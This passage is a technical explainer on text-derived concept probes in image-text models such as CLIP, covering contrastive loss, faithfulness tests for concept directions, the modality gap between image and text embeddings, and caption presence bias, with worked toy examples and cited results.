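# Text-derived probes for concepts in image and other non-language representations

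## What a text-derived probe is and what makes it faithful

A text-derived probe is a direction in a neural network's representation space that a researcher computes from words alone and then uses to detect or change a concept in images, audio or other non-language data. To look for stripes in photographs, for example, the researcher uses the text half of an image-text model to turn a phrase such as "a photo of something striped" into a vector (a list of numbers), then measures how closely each photograph's vector points the same way. The researcher doesn't need to collect or label any striped pictures. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) used such directions to examine image classifiers, including one for chest X-rays, where labelled examples of each concept are expensive.

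The shortcut assumes that the direction a word picks out in the text half is also the direction along which the image half represents what the word names. A probe is faithful when this assumption holds. Researchers check it in several ways, and a direction that passes one check can fail another.

### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is the vector a model computes to represent an image, a text or another input. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

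Most work on text-derived probes uses CLIP, a contrastive image-text model. It has one encoder for images and one for texts, trained so that matching images and captions have more similar embeddings than mismatched ones. Each training step computes all N × N similarities between the images and captions in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts the encoders to raise the N similarities of real pairs and lower the rest. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs.

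Write s<sub>ij</sub> for the cosine similarity of image i and text j, and τ for a "temperature" that sets how strongly small differences count. Averaged over the batch, the loss that Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, set out is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

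The left fraction is the probability of the right caption given the image. The right fraction is the probability of the right image given the caption. A batch of two pairs, with invented similarities, is enough to see it work:

| | "a striped shirt" | "a brown dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the shirt | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.10 | 0.25 |

At τ = 0.07, the value at which CLIP's training started, the probability of the correct caption is 0.81 for the shirt photo and 0.89 for the dog photo (the rows). The probability of the correct photo is 0.95 for the shirt caption but only 0.67 for the dog caption (the columns), because the dog caption's similarity to its own photo, 0.25, is not far above its similarity to the shirt photo, 0.20. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these four probabilities, which are 0.21, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.40, so it equals 0.195. Training will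 therefore push hardest to reduce the similarity between the shirt photo and the dog caption.

CLIP also learns the temperature during training, with a minimum of 0.01. At that minimum, the same four similarities give a loss of about 0.0017, so very small margins are enough for a low loss.

Adding 0.3 to every cell of the table would not change the loss, which depends only on differences within a row or column. A cosine of 0.25 with "striped" therefore does not mean that an image is a quarter striped, or even striped at all. The loss also does not require images and texts to share one region of the space, and in practice they occupy separate regions, an offset known as the modality gap.

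### Classifying images with words

To decide whether a photo shows a dog or a cat, a user of CLIP embeds the photo, embeds "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the text with the higher cosine. This is zero-shot classification: it needs no labelled training images for the task. If z is the image embedding and t<sub>dog</sub> the text embedding, both scaled to length one, the dog score is

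$$\text{score}_{\text{dog}} = \frac{z \cdot t_{\text{dog}}}{\tau}$$

That is a weighted sum of the image embedding's coordinates, with weights t<sub>dog</sub>/τ. It has the same form as a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on frozen embeddings to test whether some information can be read from them. The only difference is that these weights come from the text encoder. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) applies the same interpretation to SigLIP, a later contrastive model.

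With two classes, the choice depends only on the sign of z · (t<sub>dog</sub> − t<sub>cat</sub>), so the relevant direction is the difference between the two text embeddings. At τ = 0.01, even the small gap between cosines of 0.27 and 0.21 makes "dog" about 400 times as probable as "cat". "Striped" has no built-in opposing class, so a yes-or-no answer requires either a threshold or an opposite such as "a photo of something plain", and a different opposite gives a different direction.

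Radford and colleagues compared text-derived weights with ordinary linear probes trained on the same image embeddings with all the available labels. They treated the trained probes' performance as a rough ceiling. On most datasets the text-derived classifier scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower, and it came within three points on only five. These scores come from 2021 models, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that the embeddings contained information that the text-derived weights did not fully use.

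However, the zero-shot classifier did well against probes trained on few examples, on average matching one trained on four labelled images per class. Radford and colleagues argue that this is because a single picture contains many concepts and doesn't show which one it is meant to illustrate, whereas a phrase states the concept directly. The estimated number of labelled images a probe needed to match the zero-shot classifier ranged from less than one per class on two datasets, of flower species and satellite photographs, to 184 on another.

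### The usual recipe

A label alone makes a poor probe because it can be ambiguous and because single-word captions were rare in CLIP's training data. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 image classes, contains both. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone, and that averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5.

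For "striped", the recipe runs as follows:

1. Fill several templates: "a photo of a striped object", "a close-up of a striped surface", "a drawing of something striped".
2. Encode each sentence and scale its embedding to length one.
3. Average the embeddings.
4. Scale the average to length one.

The result is a text-derived direction, and an image's concept score is the cosine between that direction and the image's embedding. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, follow the same steps with CLIP but also centre the embeddings, subtracting each modality's mean before comparing the two to reduce the effect of the modality gap.

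The dot product is linear, so the score from the averaged direction equals the average of the individual templates' scores, multiplied by a constant. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of anything peculiar to one wording, but it doesn't remove associations that all the wordings share. For example, if every template mentioned a shirt, the averaged direction would partly represent "shirt".

Models that generate text need a variant of this method because they have no separate text encoder that outputs one embedding per sentence. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma-3-27B, an open model that accepts images and text, with "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They recorded the internal activations at the last token, subtracted the average activations for 50 unrelated words, and scaled the result to length one.

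### Concept activation vectors

The older way to get a concept direction uses pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, with "striped" as its leading example. An analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, runs both through an image classifier, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. Image-derived directions such as this one serve as the reference for text-derived ones.

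Kim and colleagues tested whether a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes. For each zebra photo, they took the dot product of the output's gradient with the "striped" vector, which measures how the output changes when the activations move slightly along that vector. The score is the fraction of zebra photos for which this change is positive. Any two sets of photos yield a vector, even a meaningless one, so they retrained the vector against different random sets of photos, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose scores consistently differed from one half.

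The meaning of an image-derived vector depends on both the images that show the concept and the images they are compared with. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a network that classifies skin lesions. Vectors for medical concepts reached only 50 to 65% accuracy when the comparison images were random, but 60 to 75% when experts had marked those images as lacking the concept. A text-derived direction avoids having to choose images, but it depends on how people use the word.

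### Four tests of faithfulness

Suppose someone has a direction labelled "striped", from whichever source. Four separate questions bear on whether it deserves the label.

- *Detection*: does the score separate images with stripes from images without them? The measure is accuracy on labelled images, or the chance that a random striped image outscores a random plain one.
- *Specificity*: does the score fall when only the stripes are removed? This needs matched pairs, such as a striped shirt and the same photo with the pattern edited out.
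- *Agreement*: does the direction match one learned from images? The measure is the cosine between the two, or how often the nearest text direction to an image-derived one names the same concept.
- *Causal effect*: does moving the model's activations along the direction change its output in the way the label promises, so that the model now describes a plain shirt as striped?

Detection is the easiest test to run and the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. If most of the striped images in a test set show zebras, a direction that tracks savannah grass will score well. But that direction fails on specificity, because editing the stripes off a zebra will hardly change the image's score. Such associations occur in practice. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

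Nicolson and colleagues produced the fault deliberately, using a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes. In one version only triangles could be red, and the network's "red" vector tilted towards "triangle". The sensitivity score then indicated that the class "striped triangles" depended on redness. But only stripes and shape defined that class, and the network had correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it was probably not using red at all.

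Agreement can fail even when detection is perfect. Suppose a model's first activation equals stripes plus image contrast, and its second equals contrast alone. The best detector subtracts the second activation from the first, which is the direction (1, −1), and recovers stripes exactly. But adding stripes to an image moves the activations along (1, 0), and the cosine between the two directions is only 0.71. Adding (1, −1) to the activations would raise stripes by two, with the unwanted side effect of lowering contrast by one.

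Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this divergence in real networks. They built matched pairs of images by adding timestamps to skin photographs, brightening hand X-rays and altering single body parts of synthetic birds, which gave them the true direction of each concept. In a VGG16 image network, trained classifiers separated the images better at the layers tested, but the difference between the average activations with and without the concept lay closer to the true direction. So a low agreement score does not by itself show that the text-derived direction is wrong, because the image-derived reference may be the inaccurate one. Since CLIP's loss uses text embeddings as classifier weights, they might resemble the detector in the example more than the true direction, though this is a guess from the form of the loss.

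How closely text and image representations appear to align also depends on the measure. For 150 concepts in Gemma-3-27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues looked up the nearest text direction to each image-derived one. The concepts matched in 4% of cases at layer 13, 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53, compared with 0.7% by chance. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the smaller Gemma 3 4B, where cosine similarity distinguishes matching from mismatched pairs of texts and images in early layers as well as late ones. The two results are compatible, because a matching pair can be more similar than a typical mismatched pair but less similar than the closest of 149 mismatched pairs. The nearest-match test is stricter and closer to what an analyst needs when naming a direction.

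For "striped", the clearest difference is between detecting the concept and measuring its causal effect. Nicolson and colleagues trained "striped" vectors at several layers of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and every one was more than 96% accurate. The sensitivity score indicated that stripes push the network towards "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer, but it indicated no such influence in earlier layers, so an analyst who tested only one layer could have reached either conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues also proved that vectors in two layers can have identical effects only under very restrictive conditions on the computation between those layers, so some disagreement is expected.

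Colour is an even clearer example of how an accurate probe can have little causal effect. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, trained colour probes on the image representations of three open models and got between 99.6 and 100% accuracy on new test images. They then took photographs of, for example, a red flower, removed the activations' component along "red", and added the same amount along "blue". With the trained probes' directions, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 reported the new colour in 3.7% of trials, and InternVL2.5 in 61.1%. Directions made from average activations succeeded in 84.7 to 95.7% of trials. All of these directions came from images, so poor causal effect isn't specific to directions derived from text. The stripes-and-contrast example would lead us to expect it from directions trained only to separate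 classes.

A success rate does not show how large the effect should be. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the change in the model's output when a vector is added with the change when the image contains the concept. A ratio near 1 means that adding the vector for "striped" when the image shows a plain shirt affects the answer about as much as showing a striped shirt. Across six models, most categories of concept scored above 0.85. The ratio covers only the answer that names the concept, so a vector could score well and still disturb the rest of the description.

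Text-derived directions did worse than image-derived ones on this test in Gemma-3-27B, the one large model where Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared them. Text-derived directions never led the model to report the concept when added at the positions where it processes the image, at any layer or strength tried. Image-derived directions at layer 21 led it to report seeing the absent object in nearly half of trials.

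## The gap between image and text embeddings

The modality gap keeps images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, so a photo of a dog tends to lie closer to a photo of a truck than to the words "a photo of a dog". In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) used CLIP and SigLIP to search mixed collections of images and texts, and found that items of the query's own modality almost always ranked above its true match in the other modality.

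A text-derived probe takes its direction from text embeddings but scores image embeddings, which lie on the other side of the gap. A toy space with three coordinates shows when this matters. The first coordinate stands for "dog", the second for "cat" and the third for modality.

| | Dog | Cat | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cat photo | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cat drawing | 0 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
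| "dog" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| "cat" | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Every vector has length one (to within rounding), so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine. The word "dog" has a score of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 with the dog photo and −0.64 with the cat photo. Both scores are negative, but the dog photo still correctly ranks higher because the gap lowers both scores by the same 0.64.

The cat drawing lies nearer to the texts along the modality coordinate, so the gap lowers its score for "dog" by only 0.16. Its score is therefore −0.16, which wrongly ranks it above the dog photo even though it doesn't contain the concept "dog".

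Centring the texts restores the order. The mean of the two texts is (0.3, 0.3, −0.8), and subtracting it turns "dog" into (0.3, −0.3, 0). The dog photo now scores 0.18, the cat photo −0.18 and the cat drawing −0.29.

Centring the images instead would not have helped. Write x for an image embedding, t for a text embedding, and μ<sub>x</sub> and μ<sub>t</sub> for the two means. Then

$$(x-\mu_x)\cdot(t-\mu_t) = x\cdot t \;-\; x\cdot\mu_t \;-\; \mu_x\cdot t \;+\; \mu_x\cdot\mu_t$$

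The term x · μ<sub>t</sub> is the image's average score over all texts, and subtracting it can change how a word ranks the images. The term μ<sub>x</sub> · t is the word's average score over all images, and subtracting it can change which word fits an image best. The last term is a constant. So an analyst who ranks images by one word needs to centre the texts, and an analyst who compares words on one image needs to centre the images. (Rescaling the centred vectors to length one, as many people do, has further effects.)

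### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the distance between means, ‖μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub>‖. For the two photos and two words above it is 1.6, out of a possible 2. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that this measure doesn't account for which text belongs to which image. The distance could be zero even if every caption were on the wrong photo, as long as the two clouds of embeddings filled the same region. It also doesn't account for how widely each modality spreads, although a given distance matters more between two tight clusters than between two broad ones.

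They propose the relative modality gap. If D<sub>match</sub> is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and D<sub>within</sub> the average distance between two inputs of the same modality, then

$$\text{RMG} = \frac{D_{\text{match}}}{D_{\text{within}} + D_{\text{match}}}$$

where the distance between two embeddings is (1 − cosine)/2. In the toy space D<sub>match</sub> is 0.64 and D<sub>within</sub> is 0.18, which gives 0.78. A value of 0.5 would mean that an image is as far from its own caption as from a typical other image.

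Whether a method seems to work can depend on how the gap is measured. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) attached small trainable networks to two frozen models, CLAP for audio and text and FLAVA for images and text, and converted the outputs into probability vectors, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. The distance between the modalities' means fell by 97 to 99% compared with the frozen models, and retrieval performance mostly held up. But probability vectors tend to lie close together, so Gupta and colleagues also divided the distance by the spread within each modality. With one network on Clotho, a set of captioned sound recordings, the conversion cut the distance from 0.323 to 0.011 but the relative measure only from 0.353 to 0.336, so nearly all of the fall in distance was a change of scale. On another audio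 set, AudioCaps, the relative measure fell from 0.285 to 0.180, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the fall in raw distance would suggest.

### When a classifier works on both sides

The cat drawing caused trouble because it differed from the photos along the gap. If all images shared one position along the gap and all texts shared another, the gap would be a constant offset and do little harm. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) tested how close real models come to a constant offset, because they wanted to find an image classifier's errors by feeding it sentences.

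For each matching image and caption, they computed the gap vector g = x − y, the image embedding minus the caption embedding. They used CLIP and COCO, a dataset of everyday photos with five captions each and labels for 80 kinds of object. The cosine between a single pair's gap vector and the average gap vector was 0.70, and it rose to 0.94 when they first averaged the image and caption embeddings within each class. The class-level cosine on ImageNet was 0.83. For single pairs in other contrastive models, the cosine was 0.67 in ConVIRT (medical images and text), 0.79 in VideoCLIP and 0.79 in CLASP (protein sequences and text).

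The gap vector for a COCO pair has an average length of 1.18. At a cosine of 0.70, its component along the shared offset is about 0.83 and its component at right angles is about 0.84, so the part specific to one pair is as large as the part common to all pairs. For class averages, the gap is 0.88 long and the component at right angles is only about 0.30, so the constant offset describes classes well but individual photos poorly.

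Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap is close to perpendicular to the variation among images: the cosine between a centred image embedding and the average gap vector was 0.00 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. From this geometry they derived a proposition about transfer. Take a linear classifier Wx, where the matrix W has one row per class, and train it on image embeddings to minimise squared error plus a penalty on the size of W. Suppose that

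- every matching pair has the same gap vector g;
- all images have the same coordinate along g;
- apart from that coordinate, the image embeddings average to zero.

Then the classifier gives exactly the same output for a caption as for its image.

The proof is short. By the second assumption, each image embedding is x = x<sub>⊥</sub> + kg, where x<sub>⊥</sub> is perpendicular to g and k is the same for all images. Let e be the target output, shifted so that the targets average to zero. The third assumption removes the cross term when the square is multiplied out, which leaves

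$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx-e\rVert^2 = k^2\lVert Wg\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx_\perp-e\rVert^2$$

Only the first term on the right side depends on Wg, so the training loss is lowest when Wg is zero, and the size penalty also favors this. By the first assumption, Wx − Wy = Wg = 0.

Each assumption prevents a different failure. If images varied along g, the classifier could use that coordinate to tell classes apart, and would then misclassify texts, which all lie far away along it. If the remaining coordinates did not average to zero, the classifier could use the constant kg as a bias term, and every class score for texts would be off by a fixed amount. If gap vectors differed from pair to pair, the outputs would differ by W times the pair's own remainder, which training does not keep small.

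The proposition doesn't cover the raw embedding of a word. In the toy space, "dog" has a coordinate of −0.8 along the gap, while the trained classifier's coordinate is 0. "Dog" minus "cat", (0.6, −0.6, 0), meets the condition, as does the centred "dog". The theory therefore supports using contrasts and centred directions rather than single uncentred words.

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the 80 COCO objects from one modality and applied them to the other. They scored them by macro F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found, and gives each kind of object equal weight. These are the results for linear classifiers:

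| Training data | Same modality | Other modality | Other modality, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.617 |
| Captions | 0.663 | 0.483 | 0.477 |

The main text of the paper reports the top row. The bottom row, from its appendix, is the relevant case for text-derived probes. There, centring raised micro F1 from 0.532 to 0.578 but did not raise macro F1. Micro F1 pools all decisions, which gives common objects more weight, so the gain probably went to common objects while rarer ones lost a little. A small nonlinear network trained on captions did better on images, with a macro F1 of 0.593 before centring and 0.617 after.

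Zhang and colleagues also report that the image-trained linear classifier gave the same prediction for a photo and its caption 96.4% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach on this measure because most of the 80 objects are missing from any one photo, and a classifier that always predicted "no" would score 100%. An untrained classifier with random weights reached 86.4%, though its macro F1 was only 0.044.

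Transfer from words was weaker still on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on sentences made from 80 templates and 1,000 class names. It correctly classified 99.7% of new sentences but only 49.5% of images, or 50.5% after centring. A classifier trained on images correctly classified 70.9% of images and 85.2% of sentences. They attribute the weak transfer from text to the sentences, which vary too little for the classifier to learn a good boundary. A classifier that only has to separate templates filled with different nouns can rely on almost any difference between the nouns.

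### What a constant offset leaves out

If every class had the same gap vector, the text embeddings would be a shifted copy of the image embeddings. Ranking the other classes by their distance from "dog" would then give the same order in both. Schrodi and colleagues checked this with the Kendall distance, the share of pairs that two rankings put in a different order. For example, if the neighbours of "dog", from nearest to farthest, are wolf, fox, cat among the images and cat, wolf, fox among the texts, two of the three pairs are in a different order and the distance is 0.67. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones average 0.5.

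On three 100-class subsets of ImageNet, the distance was between 0.497 and 0.508 for both CLIP and SigLIP. Only CLIP on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, did clearly better, at 0.34. By this measure, the order of neighbours in one modality gives almost no information about the order in the other.

This finding and the 0.94 reported by Zhang and colleagues can both hold, though they seem to conflict. On ImageNet, a class's gap vector of length 1.00 with a cosine of 0.83 to the average has a component of about 0.56 perpendicular to that average, which is easily enough to reorder neighbours. Zero-shot classification can still work, because it needs each image to be nearest to its own class name and doesn't depend on the order of the other 99. The Kendall distance also weights all pairs in the ranking equally. Most pairs compare unrelated classes, such as whether "dog" is closer to "lamp"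 or to "bridge", so part of the disagreement may be noise.

Schrodi and colleagues found that the mean CLIP embeddings of images and texts are similar in most coordinates but differ greatly in a few, and that two of those few are enough to separate images from texts perfectly. Sharma and Saxena tested 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, and found that the direction along which pooled image and text embeddings vary most accounted for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the two means. After centring both modalities, they could still tell images from texts in 21 of the 23 cases. The distributions therefore differ in shape as well as in mean, and no shift can remove the difference in shape.

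Schrodi and colleagues also measured agreement between text-derived and image-derived directions. For each attribute and object in MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states, they averaged the text embeddings of all phrases containing the word and subtracted the overall mean. They did the same with images. The average cosine between the text and image directions was 0.39 in CLIP and 0.46 in SigLIP. When they instead shifted the word embeddings by the gap vector, the cosine rose to 0.86 in both models, yet accuracy at recognising attributes and objects hardly changed. This is because shifting every word towards the images also brings "wet" closer to pictures of dry things. A high cosine after such a correction is therefore weak evidence that a word's embedding matches its concept in images.

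### Why the gap forms

Liang and colleagues named the modality gap in 2022 and traced it to initialisation. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, so two separately initialised encoders start with separate cones. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the gap exists before training. Over 50 random initialisations of CLIP, the distance between the modalities was much larger than the spread within either.

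They then proved that training could turn two tight clusters into a constant, perpendicular gap. The loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from the others. The texts nearest the images are similar to all of them and so get the strongest push, which means that training first flattens each cluster along the gap. Once the clusters are flat, the pull and the push along the gap cancel, as long as each text receives a total matching probability of one. Training then aligns the modalities in every other direction and leaves the offset unchanged. Removing the offset would not lower the loss, because adding a constant to every similarity does not affect it.

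A gap can also form between encoders that start with identical weights. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two such image encoders on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training, the distance between the means of their embeddings grew to 0.75. At 0.09 it was only 0.07. They attribute the gap to pairs that the model can't match correctly. When a wrong match outscores the right one, the loss grows with the difference divided by the temperature, so it becomes very large at 0.01. If the model can't correct the order, it can still reduce the loss by making all the similarities nearly equal, which crowds one modality into a cluster at some distance from the other.

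Mismatched training pairs can also create a gap. Schrodi and colleagues searched for the best positions of two images and two texts on a circle, and the best solution had a gap when two of the six training pairs were mismatched but none when all the pairs were clean. In a larger test, they started two encoders with the same weights and trained them on pairs of identical photos, which left a distance of 0.058 between the mean embeddings. When they randomly cropped one photo in 50% of the training pairs, the distance rose to 0.265. Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and Schrodi and colleagues regard this information imbalance as the main cause of the gap.

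These experiments are more consistent with each other than the competing explanations for them are. The paired digits in the experiment by Mager and colleagues differed in rotation, crop and noise, so those pairs did not match perfectly either. The combination of a low temperature and imperfectly matched pairs seems to produce a large gap, and CLIP has both.

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which embeddings leave some dimensions of the space unused. They prove that if the embeddings can use the whole space, there is no gap at the lowest possible loss. If each modality is confined to a different hyperplane (a flat subspace with one dimension fewer), the gap shrinks only to the smallest angle between the two hyperplanes. CLIP's embeddings do leave dimensions unused. Chowers and colleagues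 object that a gap also forms in simulations where the points start out spread equally in all directions. However, Yi and colleagues analyse the best possible solution, while Chowers and colleagues analyse how the embeddings change during training, which can reach almost zero loss while a gap remains. Collapse could therefore contribute to CLIP's gap even if a gap can form without it.

### Whether closing the gap helps

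Across 98 contrastive models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with a larger gap did slightly better at retrieval and zero-shot classification, probably because larger models trained on more data perform better and also have larger gaps. Among models trained on the same dataset, those with a smaller gap tended to do better in seven of ten comparisons, though few of these correlations were statistically significant.

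Altering a trained model's embeddings to close the gap has given mixed results. Yi and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings by the difference between the image and text means, then rescaled them to length one. Accuracy fell from 63.3 to 60.4% on ImageNet and from 89.0 to 81.0% on CIFAR-10. Deleting the coordinates that differ most between modalities reduced ImageNet accuracy to 49.5%. Their own method, which projects both modalities onto the dimensions they share, closed the gap slightly more than the shift did, with ImageNet accuracy at 62.5%. They suggest it did not improve on the unaltered model because the two modalities order their neighbours differently.

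Sharma and Saxena show that such methods differ more than they seem to. They applied four operations to CLIP and SigLIP embeddings and recorded the average change in three tasks. Retrieval means finding the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, and is scored by the share of queries whose match ranks near the top. Mixed search means finding the match in a collection that contains both images and texts, and is scored from 0 to 1.

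| Operation | Zero-shot accuracy (points) | Retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the gap direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the coordinate along the gap direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length one | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Centre each modality fully, then rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Subtracting a fixed offset from an image embedding lowers each class's score in proportion to the class name's coordinate along the gap. If all class names had the same coordinate, as in the toy space, no prediction would change. In the experiment, 27% of predictions changed, with 7.8% of images going from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. So class names vary along the gap, by enough to change predictions when the top classes have similar cosines.

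Rescaling after the deletion does further damage because the remaining vectors have different lengths. Without the modality coordinate, the dog photo in the toy space has length 0.6 and the cat drawing 0.98. Rescaling therefore multiplies the photo's score by 1.67 and the drawing's by 1.02, a difference unrelated to whether either image shows a dog. When Sharma and Saxena corrected for these lengths, they recovered 95% of the lost retrieval performance.

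Full centring was the only operation that improved classification. It removes each class name's average score over the images, so a name that scores highly on every image loses its advantage. This probably helps most when all classes are equally common in the test set, as in ImageNet.

Chowers and colleagues found that narrowing the gap can instead make results more stable. They shift the set being searched, for example the class names, but only along the part of the gap vector perpendicular to the variation within that set. This changes every candidate's squared distance to the query by the same amount, so the nearest one stays the nearest. With the two modalities closer together, a small error in a text embedding is less likely to move an image across the boundary between two classes. In tests on several models, accuracy stayed the same while resistance to random noise and to coarse rounding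 of the embeddings improved. Accuracy after rewording the text also improved, which is useful for probes because changing the template alone can lower such models' accuracy by more than six percentage points.

Other researchers close the gap by changing how the model is trained. In CLIP's loss, the wrong matches for an image are always texts. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, swapping some of the images and texts in each batch so that some wrong matches came from the same modality and grouping embeddings by modality no longer lowered the loss. With 1% swapped, the distance between means was 0.12 instead of 0.88, and ImageNet zero-shot accuracy was 54.0% instead of 51.9%. With 50% swapped, the distance fell to 0.05, but accuracy fell to 46.3%. Raising the temperature to 0.70 reduced the distance to 0.02 and accuracy to 15.5%, so the size of the gap doesn't determine how well words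 classify images.

Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, argue that closing the gap helps with clustering. Retrieval depends only on which item scores highest, but clustering depends on absolute distances, and an offset between modalities stretches every cluster that contains both. They added two terms to the loss, one that pulls matching pairs together and one that spreads different pairs apart. On COCO, the distance between the image and text means fell from 0.47 to 0.03. A standard measure of cluster quality rose from 13.0 to 23.6 out of 100, while the share of queries with the right match ranked first fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. The smaller gap may not explain all of the improvement in clustering, because a version of CLIP with a fixed temperature had a distance of only 0.12 and its cluster quality was still 13.0.

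### Which uses of a probe suffer

Ranking images by one word is usually safe. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, full centring changed retrieval by only 0.014, which suggests that images rarely differ enough along the gap to change a ranking. But those tests used COCO and Flickr30k, both collections of everyday photos. Cases like the cat drawing are more likely in an archive that mixes photos with drawings, scans or screenshots, so an analyst working with one should at least check whether centring the texts changes the order.

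Thresholds are much more fragile. Grassucci and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.33 between matching images and captions on COCO, and 0.21 between matching sounds and texts in a set of video clips. A cut-off that works for images could therefore reject most sounds that contain the concept. Centring doesn't give zero a fixed meaning, because a score of zero then means that the input matches the word as well as the average input in the collection does. About half the collection might score above zero for "indoors", while a score of zero for "zebra" would normally mean that there is no zebra. Adding photos to the collection can also change the score of a photo already in it, because the mean changes. Setting the cut-off therefore requires labelled examples for each concept and each modality.

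Text-derived probes are least reliable for comparing concepts. If a photo scores 0.25 for "striped" and 0.22 for "red", the difference may exist only because "striped" scores higher on every photo. Centring the image embeddings removes this average difference, but one word's scores may still vary more widely than the other's. Similarity between two text-derived directions is also a poor guide to similarity between the visual concepts, given how differently the two modalities order their neighbours. Finding out whether a model represents "striped" and "spotted" alike in images requires comparing directions learned from images.

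## How captions shape which concepts words can find

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the modality gap mainly to the information imbalance between images and captions. This imbalance also affects which concepts we can find with a word. A photo of a red apple shows its colour, the table under it and the direction of the light, but its caption may be just "an apple". The image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so it has to produce an embedding that fits whichever caption comes with the photo.

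A small example shows what the best compromise looks like. Let the first coordinate stand for "apple" and the second for "red". Suppose that 80% of photos of red apples have the caption "an apple", with text embedding (1, 0), and 20% have "a red apple", with text embedding (0.71, 0.71). The image embedding with the highest average similarity to these captions points along their average, which is (0.99, 0.15) after rescaling to length one. If every caption mentioned the colour, the best embedding would be (0.71, 0.71). The coordinate for "red" therefore falls from 0.71 to 0.15, although the apples are just as red. (The example covers only the part of the loss that pulls matching pairs together.)

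Schrodi and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms: an encoder does best when it uses a smaller scale or fewer dimensions for concepts that captions rarely mention. The text encoder has an easier task because whatever a caption names is probably in the image, so the text encoder can represent everything the caption names.

### Common words and reliably mentioned concepts

Caption presence bias is a model's tendency to represent most strongly the concepts that captions usually mention when those concepts are in the image. These aren't always the concepts whose words appear in the most captions. Suppose that, of 10,000 photos, 4,000 show something red and 20 show a zebra. If captions mention the colour for a tenth of the red photos and the zebra for 19 of the 20 zebra photos, "red" appears in 400 captions and "zebra" in 19. The bias still favours the zebra, because captions mention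 it much more reliably when it is in the image.

Schrodi and colleagues counted words in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, and found that attribute words outnumber object words. If overall frequency were decisive, models trained on such data should favour attributes. To find out whether they do, Schrodi and colleagues defined a measure of object-attribute bias, the Matching Object Attribute Distance:

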